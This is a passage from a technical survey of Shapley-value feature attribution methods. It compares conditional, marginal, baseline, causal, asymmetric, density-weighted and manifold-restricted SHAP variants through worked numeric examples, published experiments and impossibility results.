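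Besides conditional and marginal SHAP, they considered baseline Shapley, which fills every absent feature from a single reference row called the baseline. Marginal SHAP is the average of baseline Shapley values over many baselines. All three methods distribute the whole difference between the prediction and its reference value, but they differ on other properties:

| Property, stated for the model | Conditional SHAP | Marginal SHAP | Baseline Shapley |
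|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy: a feature the model never reads gets zero | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, neither does its attribution | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Linearity: attributions for two models add up to those for their sum | Fails if the feature list changes | Holds | Holds |
| Symmetry: features with equal values that the model treats alike get equal attributions | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if their baseline values are equal |

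The most striking failure is that of demand monotonicity. Suppose the model is $100x+y$ and the data contain only the rows (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally likely. Conditional SHAP gives $y$ an attribution of 16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising $y$ raises the model's output, but the attribution of $y$ falls by 24. This happens because $y$ is 0 only when $x$ is 1, so the expected output is high when $y$ is 0. A user comparing the two explanations would probably conclude that higher values of $y$ reduce the output.

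The failure of linearity is less serious. Sundararajan and Najmi explain the model $y^2$ with $y$ as the only feature, the model $x$ with $x$ as the only feature, and their sum with both features. At their chosen instance, $y$ gets 22.5 in the first explanation, nothing in the second and 13.25 in the third. But if both features are listed every time, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, for a total of 13.25. Conditional SHAP is linear as long as the list of features stays the same, so this objection is another form of the complaint about unused features.

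Symmetry fails even when the features are independent, so this failure affects marginal SHAP as well. Suppose the model is $x+y$, and each feature is either 1 or 2. If $x$ is 2 in 90% of rows and $y$ is 2 in only 10%, then at (2, 2) $x$ gets an attribution of 0.1 and $y$ gets 0.9. Janzing and colleagues consider this result sensible. The attributions explain why the prediction is above average, and $y$'s rarer value accounts for more of the difference.

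Sundararajan and Najmi favour baseline Shapley. They prove that, under some minor technical conditions, it is the only method that has the four properties in the table and is unaffected by a change in a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The user must still choose the baseline, and the attributions depend on that choice. This can be useful. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age no credit and leaves only features the applicant could change. But baseline Shapley can still run the model on unrealistic inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0), it explains the instance (2, 2) by running the model on (2, 0) and (0, 2).

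Their test on real data used records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. A linear model that predicted how the disease would progress used only three of the features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. Some of this credit arose because they estimated conditional expectations by averaging over patients who matched the instance exactly. When a feature value is unique, only one patient matches, so knowing that feature reveals the whole prediction. Adding a tiny amount of noise made every value unique and all ten attributions identical. The diabetes results therefore exaggerate the problem. But the calculation for $f(x)=x_1$ used the true distribution, so better estimation would not remove the 0.9 that $x_2$ received.

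### The reply that the credit measures information

Conditional SHAP satisfies Shapley's original axioms. Those axioms apply to the value function $v$, and $x_2$ is not a dummy in $v$ because adding it to the empty coalition raises $v$ from 0 to 1.8. Both sides accept this. Janzing and colleagues make the same point, and Chen and colleagues warn in their 2022 survey against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model. Shapley's theorem therefore can't settle the dispute. Critics of conditional SHAP need another argument for giving zero to features the model doesn't use, and they argue that an explanation should describe how the program works.

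Defenders of conditional SHAP instead want an explanation to show how the model depends on the information in each feature, which is how Frye and colleagues describe conditional attributions. On this reading, 0.9 is a sensible attribution for $x_2$. Someone who knows only $x_2$ can predict the output fairly well, while someone who already knows $x_1$ learns nothing more from $x_2$, and 0.9 is the average of these two gains. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a study of many explanation methods, found that precise links to information theory exist only when a method draws the absent features from their conditional distribution. Gnasso also considers conditional SHAP the relevant version for finding which features carry information about a prediction.

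Information about a feature can affect a model's predictions through correlated features, even when the model never reads the feature itself. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5% of the data, but marginal SHAP's overall value for sex fell to zero. Conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor who saw only the marginal values might conclude that the developers had removed a bias, even though almost no decisions had changed.

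The marginal value of zero still correctly shows that changing the sex field alone would not change the output. Conditional SHAP has the opposite weakness as an audit tool. It gives sex credit whenever the features the model uses differ between men and women, even if the model doesn't use them as stand-ins for sex. Credit for a protected feature is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model discriminates. Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out that an auditor can also look for stand-ins directly by checking which inputs correlate with sex.

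### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues (2020) argue, using two applications, that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP should depend on what the user wants to learn. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" because it credits only the features the model uses, while conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it also credits correlated features that carry the same information.

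The first example concerns loan applicants who want to know what would lower their risk score. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them with the average value, one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

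This test was almost certain to favor marginal SHAP. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting one feature to its mean changes them by exactly that feature's marginal attribution. The result still shows how conditional attributions can mislead a user who acts on them. With $f(x)=x_1$, an applicant told that $x_2$ contributes 0.9 could change $x_2$ and gain nothing. But the test only edits fields in a database. A real applicant who changes one feature may change others too, and the effect then depends on causal relations among the features.

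The second application concerns biologists who study a model only to find the genes that determine how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 true genes at every position in the ranking.

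A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops the gene that matters, marginal SHAP gives that gene zero credit, while conditional SHAP gives it some. Conditional SHAP also gives credit to genes correlated with it, so the ranking identifies candidates for laboratory tests but does not establish causes.

Chen and colleagues also found that changing the model could help about as much as switching to conditional SHAP. Marginal SHAP recovered more true genes from an Elastic Net, a linear model that tends to spread its coefficients across correlated features, than from the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculations for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. Conditional SHAP may therefore not be the most practical choice, even for users who want to learn about the data.

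### Whether the distinction settles the dispute

This distinction resolves the argument about unused features, because the attributions (2, 0) and (1.1, 0.9) measure different things about the same model and neither is a mistake. SHAP's community documentation uses the same wording, describing the interventional option for linear models as "true to the model".

The distinction does not resolve the off-manifold objection. The two applications could not have tested that objection because both used linear models, which behave the same way on hybrid inputs as on real ones. Marginal SHAP's attributions of 5 and −3 for $f_C(x)=x_1+2x_1(x_1-x_2)$ are true to the model in Chen and colleagues' sense, but they mostly describe a term that is zero on all real data.

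Janzing and colleagues' derivation is also valid for $f_C$. It correctly gives the average output after someone sets $x_1$ to 2 and leaves $x_2$ alone, but it doesn't show that this average helps explain a prediction for a real row. That claim is plausible when the model behaves the same way on and off the data, but doubtful otherwise. Frye and colleagues add that mixing values from different rows is not a controlled study of how a model depends on its inputs.

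Rozenfeld accepts that marginal SHAP can force a model to extrapolate, but calls this a practical problem that analysts can at least partly fix. He considers conditional SHAP's fault fundamental, because the method treats correlation as causation. For two features, he shows that conditional attributions are the average of the attributions under two causal assumptions, that $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and that $x_2$ influences $x_1$. With $f(x)=x_1$ at the point (2, 2), the first assumption gives attributions of (2, 0) and the second gives (0.2, 1.8), which average to (1.1, 0.9).

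The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't establish the fault. Shapley's formula always averages over the orders in which features join a coalition, and with two features the two stories are the two orders. A user who reads 0.9 as a measure of information makes no causal claim. Extrapolation also isn't always a practical matter. More data may improve a model's outputs for rare combinations, but an impossible one, such as Rozenfeld's own example of an age under 16 with a driver's licence, has no true outcome for the model to learn.

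Later papers still disagree about which version to use. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) examines the model $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ and argues that its conditional attributions are unfaithful to the formula because they contain extra terms that depend on the correlation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and does not consider the marginal one. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that "which of two conflicting explanations is correct?" is usually a badly posed question, and they ask researchers to report their assumptions instead.

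Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the conflict by rewriting the model in terms of independent factors, for which marginal and conditional SHAP agree and no hybrid is unrealistic. But correlated features can be split into independent factors in more than one way. In the running example, one option is to use $x_1$ and the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ doesn't predict. For the model $f(x)=x_1$, SHAP then gives all the credit, 2, to $x_1$. Another option is to use $x_2$ and the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ doesn't predict, in which case SHAP gives 1.8 to $x_2$ and 0.2 to the remainder. The analyst still has to decide which feature comes first, because the correlation doesn't determine the order.

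## Value functions that use causal knowledge or limit sampling to realistic regions

Neither marginal SHAP nor conditional SHAP takes into account why two features are correlated. Tom Heskes and colleagues argue in *Causal Shapley Values* that the explanation should depend on the reason. Other researchers accept setting a model's inputs but want to keep unrealistic hybrids from influencing the result. Causal Shapley values require a causal graph, while the other methods require an estimate of the data's density or a threshold for what counts as realistic.

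### Causal Shapley values

Janzing and colleagues derived marginal SHAP by separating real features from the model's inputs. Heskes and colleagues drop that separation. In their value function, a known feature is one that someone has set in the real world, and the absent features respond as they would to that intervention:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S^*)]=\int f(x_S^*,x_{\bar S})\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid do(X_S=x_S^*))\,dx_{\bar S}$$

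Take the model $f(x)=x_1$, a correlation of 0.9 and the instance (2, 2). Under any causal graph, $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $v(\{1\})=v(\{1,2\})=2$. Only $v(\{2\})$ depends on the graph:

- **$x_1$ causes $x_2$.** Setting $x_2$ to 2 has no effect on $x_1$, which keeps its mean of 0. So $v(\{2\})=0$, and the attributions are (2, 0).
- **A third factor causes both.** Setting $x_2$ again leaves $x_1$ alone, and the attributions are (2, 0).
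- **$x_2$ causes $x_1$.** Setting $x_2$ to 2 raises the mean of $x_1$ to 1.8. So $v(\{2\})=1.8$, and the attributions are (1.1, 0.9).

For this model, the causal graph determines whether the result matches marginal or conditional SHAP. If the model uses both features, a one-way causal link can produce a result that matches neither. The last column of the table shows this for the model $3x_1+x_2$. Marginal SHAP gives (6, 2) for that model, and conditional SHAP gives (4.2, 3.8).

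| Source of the correlation | Causal values for $x_1$ | Causal values for $3x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | (2, 0) | (6.9, 1.1) |
| A third factor causes both | (2, 0) | (6, 2) |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | (1.1, 0.9) | (3.3, 4.7) |
| Each influences the other | (1.1, 0.9) | (4.2, 3.8) |

Heskes and colleagues split each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in output when the feature takes its known value and the absent features keep their old distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when the distribution of the absent features shifts in response to that value. In the first row, the 6.9 for $x_1$ consists of a direct effect of 6 and an indirect effect of 0.9 through $x_2$. Marginal SHAP includes only the direct effects.

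Few analysts know the full causal graph, so the method also accepts a partial order. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the remaining correlation within each group comes from a common cause or from mutual influence. When all the features are in one group, the method reduces to marginal SHAP if the correlation comes from a common cause, and to conditional SHAP if it comes from mutual influence. On this view, marginal and conditional SHAP each make a causal assumption that users rarely state.

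Heskes and colleagues' main example uses bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. in 2011 and 2012. They trained an ensemble of trees on the date, the season and the weather, and assumed that season affects weather. They then compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 °C, 10 October and 3 December, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal SHAP explanations were nearly the same for both days and relied mostly on temperature. The causal Shapley explanations also included an effect of season, and they differed between the days because 13 °C is cool for October but warm for December.

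That difference matches how people tend to explain events, which is by contrasting them with what is normal. But the example has no correct answer to check the explanations against, and the researchers call for user studies. It also relies on a causal direction that nobody disputes, since temperature can't change the season.

Causal knowledge does not remove unrealistic inputs either, because setting an effect without changing its cause creates the same hybrids as marginal SHAP does. In the earlier example, the model is $f_C(x)=x_1+2x_1(x_1-x_2)$ and its two features are equal in every real row. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, or a third factor causes both, the causal attributions at (2, 2) are still 5 and −3.

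### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, put the causal knowledge into the orderings instead of the value function. Shapley's formula weights all orderings equally, while theirs allows unequal weights:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(P_\pi(j)\cup\{j\})-v(P_\pi(j))\bigr],\qquad \sum_\pi w(\pi)=1$$

Here $P_\pi(j)$ is the set of features that come before $j$ in the ordering $\pi$, and $v$ is the conditional value function. The main version gives zero weight to orderings that put a known effect before its cause and equal weight to all others.

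Asymmetric Shapley values drop Shapley's original symmetry axiom but keep the other three. Frye, Rowat and Feige consider symmetry too restrictive when one feature completely determines another. The two features then carry the same information, so symmetry splits the credit equally between them, but an analyst may want to give all of it to the cause.

For $f(x)=x_1$ at (2, 2), the asymmetric attributions are (2, 0) if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and (0.2, 1.8) if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. These are the two pairs that Rozenfeld averaged. The second pair gives 90% of the credit to $x_2$, which the model does not use.

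Frye, Rowat and Feige tested the method on a neural network that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small value under ordinary conditional SHAP but the largest asymmetric value, accounting for about three percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. The increase reflects sex's correlation with later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours.

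Reversing the order changes what the values measure. In simulated university admissions, 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted, and the gap arose only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In a second dataset, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. With department placed before gender, the value for gender measures what gender adds once the department is known. This value was close to zero in the first dataset and clearly positive in the second. Ordinary Shapley values cannot distinguish the two cases.

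A third experiment used one-second recordings of brain activity, divided into 178 steps, to detect epileptic seizures. Asymmetric Shapley values, computed with the steps in time order, fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. Ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole recording. Time ordering may not explain all of this difference, because the ordinary values also used the marginal value function, while the asymmetric ones used the conditional. In a more convincing check, the researchers trained new classifiers on progressively longer initial stretches of the recording, and the classifiers' accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values.

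Heskes and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that the method can't distinguish a common cause from mutual influence. Neither case puts one feature before the other, so the method gives $f(x)=x_1$ the conditional attributions (1.1, 0.9) in both. But with a common cause, changing $x_2$ would not change $x_1$ or the output.

The second objection is that asymmetric attributions can be unstable. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature gets an attribution of 1/4. If the analyst then adds a causal arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric attributions jump to 0 and 1/2, even though the data and the model are unchanged. Causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each. The same jump appeared in simulations with 100 trained neural networks. Heskes and colleagues still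 think asymmetric orderings may be preferable when the causes follow a clear order in time, as they do in the brain recordings.

### Where the causal graph comes from

All four causal structures in the table above can produce the same joint distribution of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so an analyst can't tell from observed data alone which is right. That knowledge has to come from experiments, the order of events or an expert. An analyst who assumes the wrong structure gets a different explanation, with no warning of the error.

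Among newer methods, *Causal SHAP* (2025) requires the least from the analyst. It learns the graph from the data with the PC algorithm, which infers causal arrows from the pattern of features that become independent once others are known. It then samples each absent feature given its causes and discounts attributions by the strength of the causal paths. But two correlated features on their own show no such pattern, so the algorithm can't determine the direction of the arrow in the running example. Frye, Rowat and Feige had already warned that the results of causal discovery methods vary widely.

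Do-SHAP needs a complete causal graph. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) reports that, with this graph, do-SHAP can attribute the output to every variable if each interventional value can be expressed in terms of observed data. The paper also notes that causal Shapley values use only a partial causal order to avoid dealing with hidden common causes.

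*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) argues that intervening on a whole feature is too coarse, because a feature can act through several causal links at once. It proposes intervening on individual links instead. This gives a more detailed explanation, but the result depends on every link in the graph, whereas causal Shapley values need only a rough causal ordering of the features.

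Computing time is another concern with causal Shapley values. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) replaces coalitions with a sum of the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the instance, adapted to the causal graph. The paper compares the two methods on randomly generated graphs and reports that the real gap in running time is larger than measured, because causal Shapley values would need more samples as features are added. The gradient method requires a model with useful gradients, which excludes tree ensembles. The benchmark also gives causal Shapley values the true causal model to sample from, so it does not measure how badly a wrong graph would distort the attributions, which is more worrying in practice than running time.

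### Weighting the output by the data's density

Yeh and colleagues need no causal graph. They start from baseline Shapley, with its single reference row $x'$, and multiply each output by the density of the data at that input:

$$v(S)=f(x_S^*,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S^*,x'_{\bar S})$$

The result is called Joint Baseline Shapley. A second version averages this product over many baselines. Both versions multiply the output at a hybrid that almost never occurs by a number close to zero.

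Yeh and colleagues designed their formula to be insensitive to the model's outputs where data are rare. Suppose two models satisfy $|f_1(x)-f_2(x)|\,p(x)\le\varepsilon$ everywhere. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, their outputs may differ by 1 where the density is 0.01, and by more where it is lower. To have this property, a formula must give every coalition values that differ between the two models by at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$. Baseline Shapley lacks the property because it ignores density, and conditional SHAP lacks it because it is sensitive at rare instances. Yeh and colleagues prove that only their formula has the property and also satisfies versions of linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom that apply to the model and the density together.

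The density is also faster to estimate than conditional expectations. Estimating it involves training a classifier to distinguish real rows from hybrids and converting the classifier's output into a density. On images from 50 ImageNet categories, this took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds to train a network that estimates conditional expectations. Computing the attributions then took about 1,800 seconds per image with either method, so the relative difference in total time was smaller.

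A larger problem is that the attributions add up to $f(x^*)p(x^*)-f(x')p(x')$, which is not a difference between predictions. For $f(x)=x_1$, a correlation of 0.9 and a baseline of (0, 0), the density is 0.044 at the instance (2, 2) but only about 0.00001 at (2, 0) and (0, 2). So $v(\{1,2\})=0.089$, the other three values are practically zero, and each feature gets 0.044. The model doesn't use $x_2$, yet $x_2$ receives half the credit, slightly more than conditional SHAP gives it.

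Adding 10 to the model, making it $x_1+10$, does not change ordinary Shapley attributions, but Joint Baseline Shapley now gives each feature −1.56. These attributions are negative because the instance is rarer than the baseline, even though its prediction of 12 is above the baseline's 10.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) makes the same objection with a more extreme case. The features are independent standard normals, and the model is $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/2)$, so the product of $f$ and the density depends only on $x_2$. The version that averages over baselines therefore gives $x_1$ an attribution of zero, although $x_1$ is the only feature the model uses. In the paper's test, this version ranked $x_2$ first at all 500 points.

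The image experiments point the same way. Yeh and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from 50 images and measured how quickly the output fell, where a smaller score means a faster fall:

| Quantity measured | Joint Baseline Shapley | Baseline Shapley | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output times density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Output alone | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

Density weighting won on the quantity it is built to explain. On the model's output, it did worse than the plain baseline method.

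### Restricting interventions to the data manifold

Taufiq and colleagues use the density only to decide whether an input counts at all. They keep the interventional value function but average over inputs inside a chosen region $\mathcal Z$:

$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S^*),\,X\in\mathcal Z]=\frac{E[f(X)\,1(X\in\mathcal Z)\mid do(X_S=x_S^*)]}{P(X\in\mathcal Z\mid do(X_S=x_S^*))}$$

The indicator $1(X\in\mathcal Z)$ is 1 when $X$ is inside the region $\mathcal Z$ and 0 otherwise. The region can be the smallest one that contains a given share of the data, such as 99%. Under Janzing and colleagues' causal assumptions, this method, called ManifoldShap, amounts to drawing hybrids as marginal SHAP does and discarding those outside the region.

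This method is also insensitive to rare inputs, but in a different sense from the density-weighted one. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal Z$, the value of each coalition differs by at most $\delta$, no matter how much the models differ outside it. Density weighting doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough difference can outweigh a small density. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that, among methods that average the model's output over some distribution and have this property, theirs uses a distribution as close as possible to the interventional one.

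They repeat Janzing and colleagues' objection that conditional SHAP can assign importance to features the model doesn't use. They also argue that its attributions depend too heavily on the distribution of the data. If the correlation between two features changes, the attributions change even when the model does not. Their last objection is that estimating the conditional expectations can require a second model that is harder to train than the first.

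To compare the methods, they explained the model $f(x)=x_1$ at 500 points, with a correlation of 0.85 and a region holding 99.9% of the data. Conditional SHAP gave $x_2$ the larger attribution at more than 30% of the points, the density-weighted method at about 20%, ManifoldShap at 4%, and marginal SHAP at none. Like Janzing and colleagues' tests, this one treats marginal SHAP's attributions as correct, so it measures only how far each method departs from them.

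ManifoldShap was also robust to errors in the density estimate. In a test with 50 features, the model returned $x_1$ throughout the region that held 99.9% of the data. ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first at 79% to 81% of the points, whether the density estimate was poor or exact. The density-weighted method did so at only 10% to 18% of the points. It scored 13% with the exact density, so its failure comes mainly from its definition, not from errors in the density estimate.

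The weak point of ManifoldShap is the threshold. For $f(x)=x_1$ at (2, 2) with a correlation of 0.9, the attributions can be calculated exactly:

| Share of the data inside the region | $v(\{2\})$ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no restriction) | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 99.9% | 1.09 | (1.46, 0.54) |
| 99% | 1.35 | (1.33, 0.67) |
| 95% | 1.60 | (1.20, 0.80) |
| 90% | 1.73 | (1.13, 0.87) |

A region that excludes only one real point in a thousand still shifts 27% of the credit to a feature the model doesn't use, because the region is narrow where $x_2$ is 2. At the 99% threshold, it contains only hybrids with $x_1$ between 0.81 and 2.79, so the method discards 79% of its draws and the rest have a high average $x_1$. As the region shrinks, the attributions approach those of conditional SHAP, (1.1, 0.9).

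Taufiq and colleagues found the same drift. At a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap and conditional SHAP gave very similar results. In another test, $x_2$ was the sine of $x_1$ plus a little noise, and the attributions of the unused $x_2$ spread further from zero as the region shrank. With 80% of the data inside, they no longer centred on zero. Taufiq and colleagues present the threshold as a trade-off between insensitivity and causal accuracy and leave the choice of region to future work. If two features are exactly equal, the true manifold is a line that random hybrids almost never hit, so the analyst has to widen it for the method to work.

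A feature that the model doesn't use is guaranteed zero credit only if the region is a box, meaning that the realistic range of each feature doesn't depend on the others. Correlation breaks this condition, so an unused feature can get nonzero credit. Taufiq and colleagues defend this result by arguing that a model that ignores $x_2$ can give the same outputs throughout the region as a model that uses it.

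No other formula could avoid this conflict. When the features are equal in every row, $f_A(x)=x_1$ and $f_B(x)=x_2$ agree on all real data, so a method that ignores outputs on other inputs must give both models the same attributions. If it also gave zero to each model's unused feature, both attributions would be zero, but at (2, 2) they must add up to 2. With a weaker correlation, the two models differ on real rows and the conflict is less severe. An analyst must therefore accept either some credit for unused features or some influence from unrealistic inputs.

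## The case for grouping correlated features or giving up per-feature scores

The methods described so far divide the credit between $x_1$ and $x_2$ differently, and each division follows from that method's premises. Some researchers conclude that there is no single right way to divide credit between strongly correlated features. They either give the correlated features one joint score or stop scoring features and test the model in other ways.

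### A fault in each value function

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the conditional and the marginal value function a catch-22. They object to the marginal function because it requires the model to extrapolate, which is hard to avoid with engineered features. If a third feature is the product of the first two, nearly every hybrid input that keeps the first two values and replaces the third is impossible.

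Their objection to the conditional one is that the attributions depend on which features the analyst lists, as in the BMI example. Suppose the data in the running example also contain an exact copy of $x_2$, and the model is $3x_1+x_2$. The copy carries no new information, so knowing $x_2$, the copy or both gives a value of 7.4. Knowing $x_1$ alone still gives 7.8, and knowing $x_1$ with either of the others gives 8. Shapley's formula for three features then yields

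$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(7.8)+\tfrac23(8-7.4)=3.0,\qquad \phi_2=\phi_{\text{copy}}=\tfrac13(7.4)+\tfrac16(8-7.8)=2.5$$

Without the copy, the attributions were 4.2 for $x_1$ and 3.8 for $x_2$. Adding the copy lowers the attribution of $x_1$ and raises the combined attribution of $x_2$ and its copy to 5.0. Kumar and colleagues point out that one of the two identical features might be sensitive and the other not. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could then give the sensitive feature different scores, here 3.8 and 2.5.

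Chen and colleagues advise choosing a value function by purpose, but this does not tell the analyst whether to list the copy. Causal knowledge may solve this problem. Kumar and colleagues write that if $x_2$ is known to cause its copy, asymmetric Shapley values give the copy zero and leave the other attributions as they were. The copy does get zero, but the other attributions are not preserved when the three permitted orderings have equal weight, because $x_1$ still gets 3.0 and $x_2$ gets 5.0. Kumar and colleagues also object that the results depend heavily on how much the analyst knows about the causes.

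The catch-22 is less serious when the model is linear, because hybrid inputs then do no harm, or when one feature is an exact copy of another, because an analyst can delete the copy. A correlation of 0.9 is harder to handle, because $x_2$ then shares much of its information with $x_1$ without duplicating it.

Retraining can expose the same arbitrariness. In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider models retrained with different random seeds. If one run relies more on $x_1$ and the next on $x_2$, a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between runs. In that case, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The proof takes only four lines because it starts from a strong premise, that equally good models rank the features in opposite orders.

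They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average cannot separate. If half the runs produced $f_A(x)=x_1$ and half produced $f_B(x)=x_2$, the averaged marginal attributions at (2, 2) would be (1, 1). This average is a fair description of the training procedure, but not of the model the analyst deploys.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

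A broader argument against per-feature scores comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They ask whether a user can infer from attributions how the output changes when one feature moves by up to a distance $\delta$ from its current value. The user has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as rising and falling, and any rule for choosing between them that uses only the attributions. The main theorem makes four assumptions:

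- **Completeness.** The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- **Room around the instance.** The feature can take values in an interval that extends beyond $\delta$ on both sides, and the background data have a positive probability of falling in the part beyond $\delta$.
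- **A rich model class.** For each candidate behaviour, the class contains every function that behaves that way within $\delta$ and is piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

The rule's specificity is at most 1 minus its sensitivity. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when the model has it, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first behaviour when the model has the second. Both are worst cases over the models in the class. By this standard, the rule does no better than a coin toss that ignores the model.

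The theorem covers marginal SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave it to future work, since it would need a different proof. With correlated features, conditional SHAP is not linear in their sense, because it gives $x_2$ credit in the model $f(x)=x_1$. Marginal SHAP is both complete and linear, so Caraker and colleagues are wrong to describe the theorem as showing that the two properties cannot coexist.

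The theorem does not depend on correlation or on unrealistic inputs. Neither of the running example's models, $x_1$ and $2+4x_1-2x_1^2$, uses $x_2$. Both predict 2 at the instance (2, 2) and average 0, so marginal SHAP gives both the attributions (2, 0). Yet a small increase in $x_1$ raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Unrealistic hybrids do not cause this failure, because replacing $x_2$ never changes either output. The two models differ on ordinary rows far from the instance, but SHAP averages each model's outputs over all of those rows.

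More realistic sampling would not fix this. Conditional SHAP gives (1.1, 0.9) for the first model and (0.8, 1.2) for the second, and these values do not show that the outputs move in opposite directions. The theorem therefore gives reason to doubt that changing the sampling in any way will make attributions a guide to small changes. Because it is a worst-case result, it rules out a guarantee but does not show that attributions mislead for most trained models.

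### Three ways to score a group

Grouping keeps the attributions but gives up dividing them between features that carry much the same information. In the example with a copied column, $x_2$ and its copy form an obvious group. There are three ways to score it, and they disagree even when all of them use the conditional value function:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Copy of $x_2$ | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
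| Add up ordinary attributions | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Treat the group as one player | 4.2 | – | – | 3.8 |
| Owen values | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

Aas and colleagues compute the attributions first, then add them up within each group. This shortens the explanation but keeps the distortion that Kumar and colleagues describe, so the group still gains credit from its redundant member.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) replaces the features in Shapley's formula with groups of features, so a coalition contains either all of a group or none of it. Since $x_2$ and its copy together carry the same information as $x_2$ alone, their group gets 3.8, the same score $x_2$ had before the copy was added. Grouping also saves computation. With 50 features in five groups, the number of coalitions falls by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

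Jullum and colleagues prove that the first two methods agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. In their simulations with linear models, the difference between the methods' results grew with the correlation between features. They see no reason to prefer adding up per-feature scores afterwards, which is slower and does not generally produce Shapley values for the groups.

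Owen values keep a score for each feature. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines them as Shapley values computed only from orderings in which the members of each group follow one another. For feature $j$ in group $B$, with $G$ groups in all, this gives

$$\phi_j=\sum_{T}\sum_{S\subseteq B\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\frac{|S|!\,(|B|-|S|-1)!}{|B|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T\cup S\cup\{j\})-v(Q_T\cup S)\bigr]$$

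Here $T$ runs over sets of the other groups, and $Q_T$ contains all the features in those groups. The first fraction divides credit between groups, and the second divides it within a group. The members' scores add up to the score the group would get as a single player, so in the example $x_2$ and its copy share 3.8 equally.

### When grouping removes the unrealistic inputs

Marginal SHAP gave attributions of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3) for the three models that agree whenever $x_1=x_2$. If we treat the pair as one player, no coalition contains only one of the two features, so the model never receives an input such as $x_1=2$, $x_2=0$. The only coalition values left are $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $v(\{1,2\})=2$, so the pair gets 2 in all three models under both marginal and conditional SHAP.

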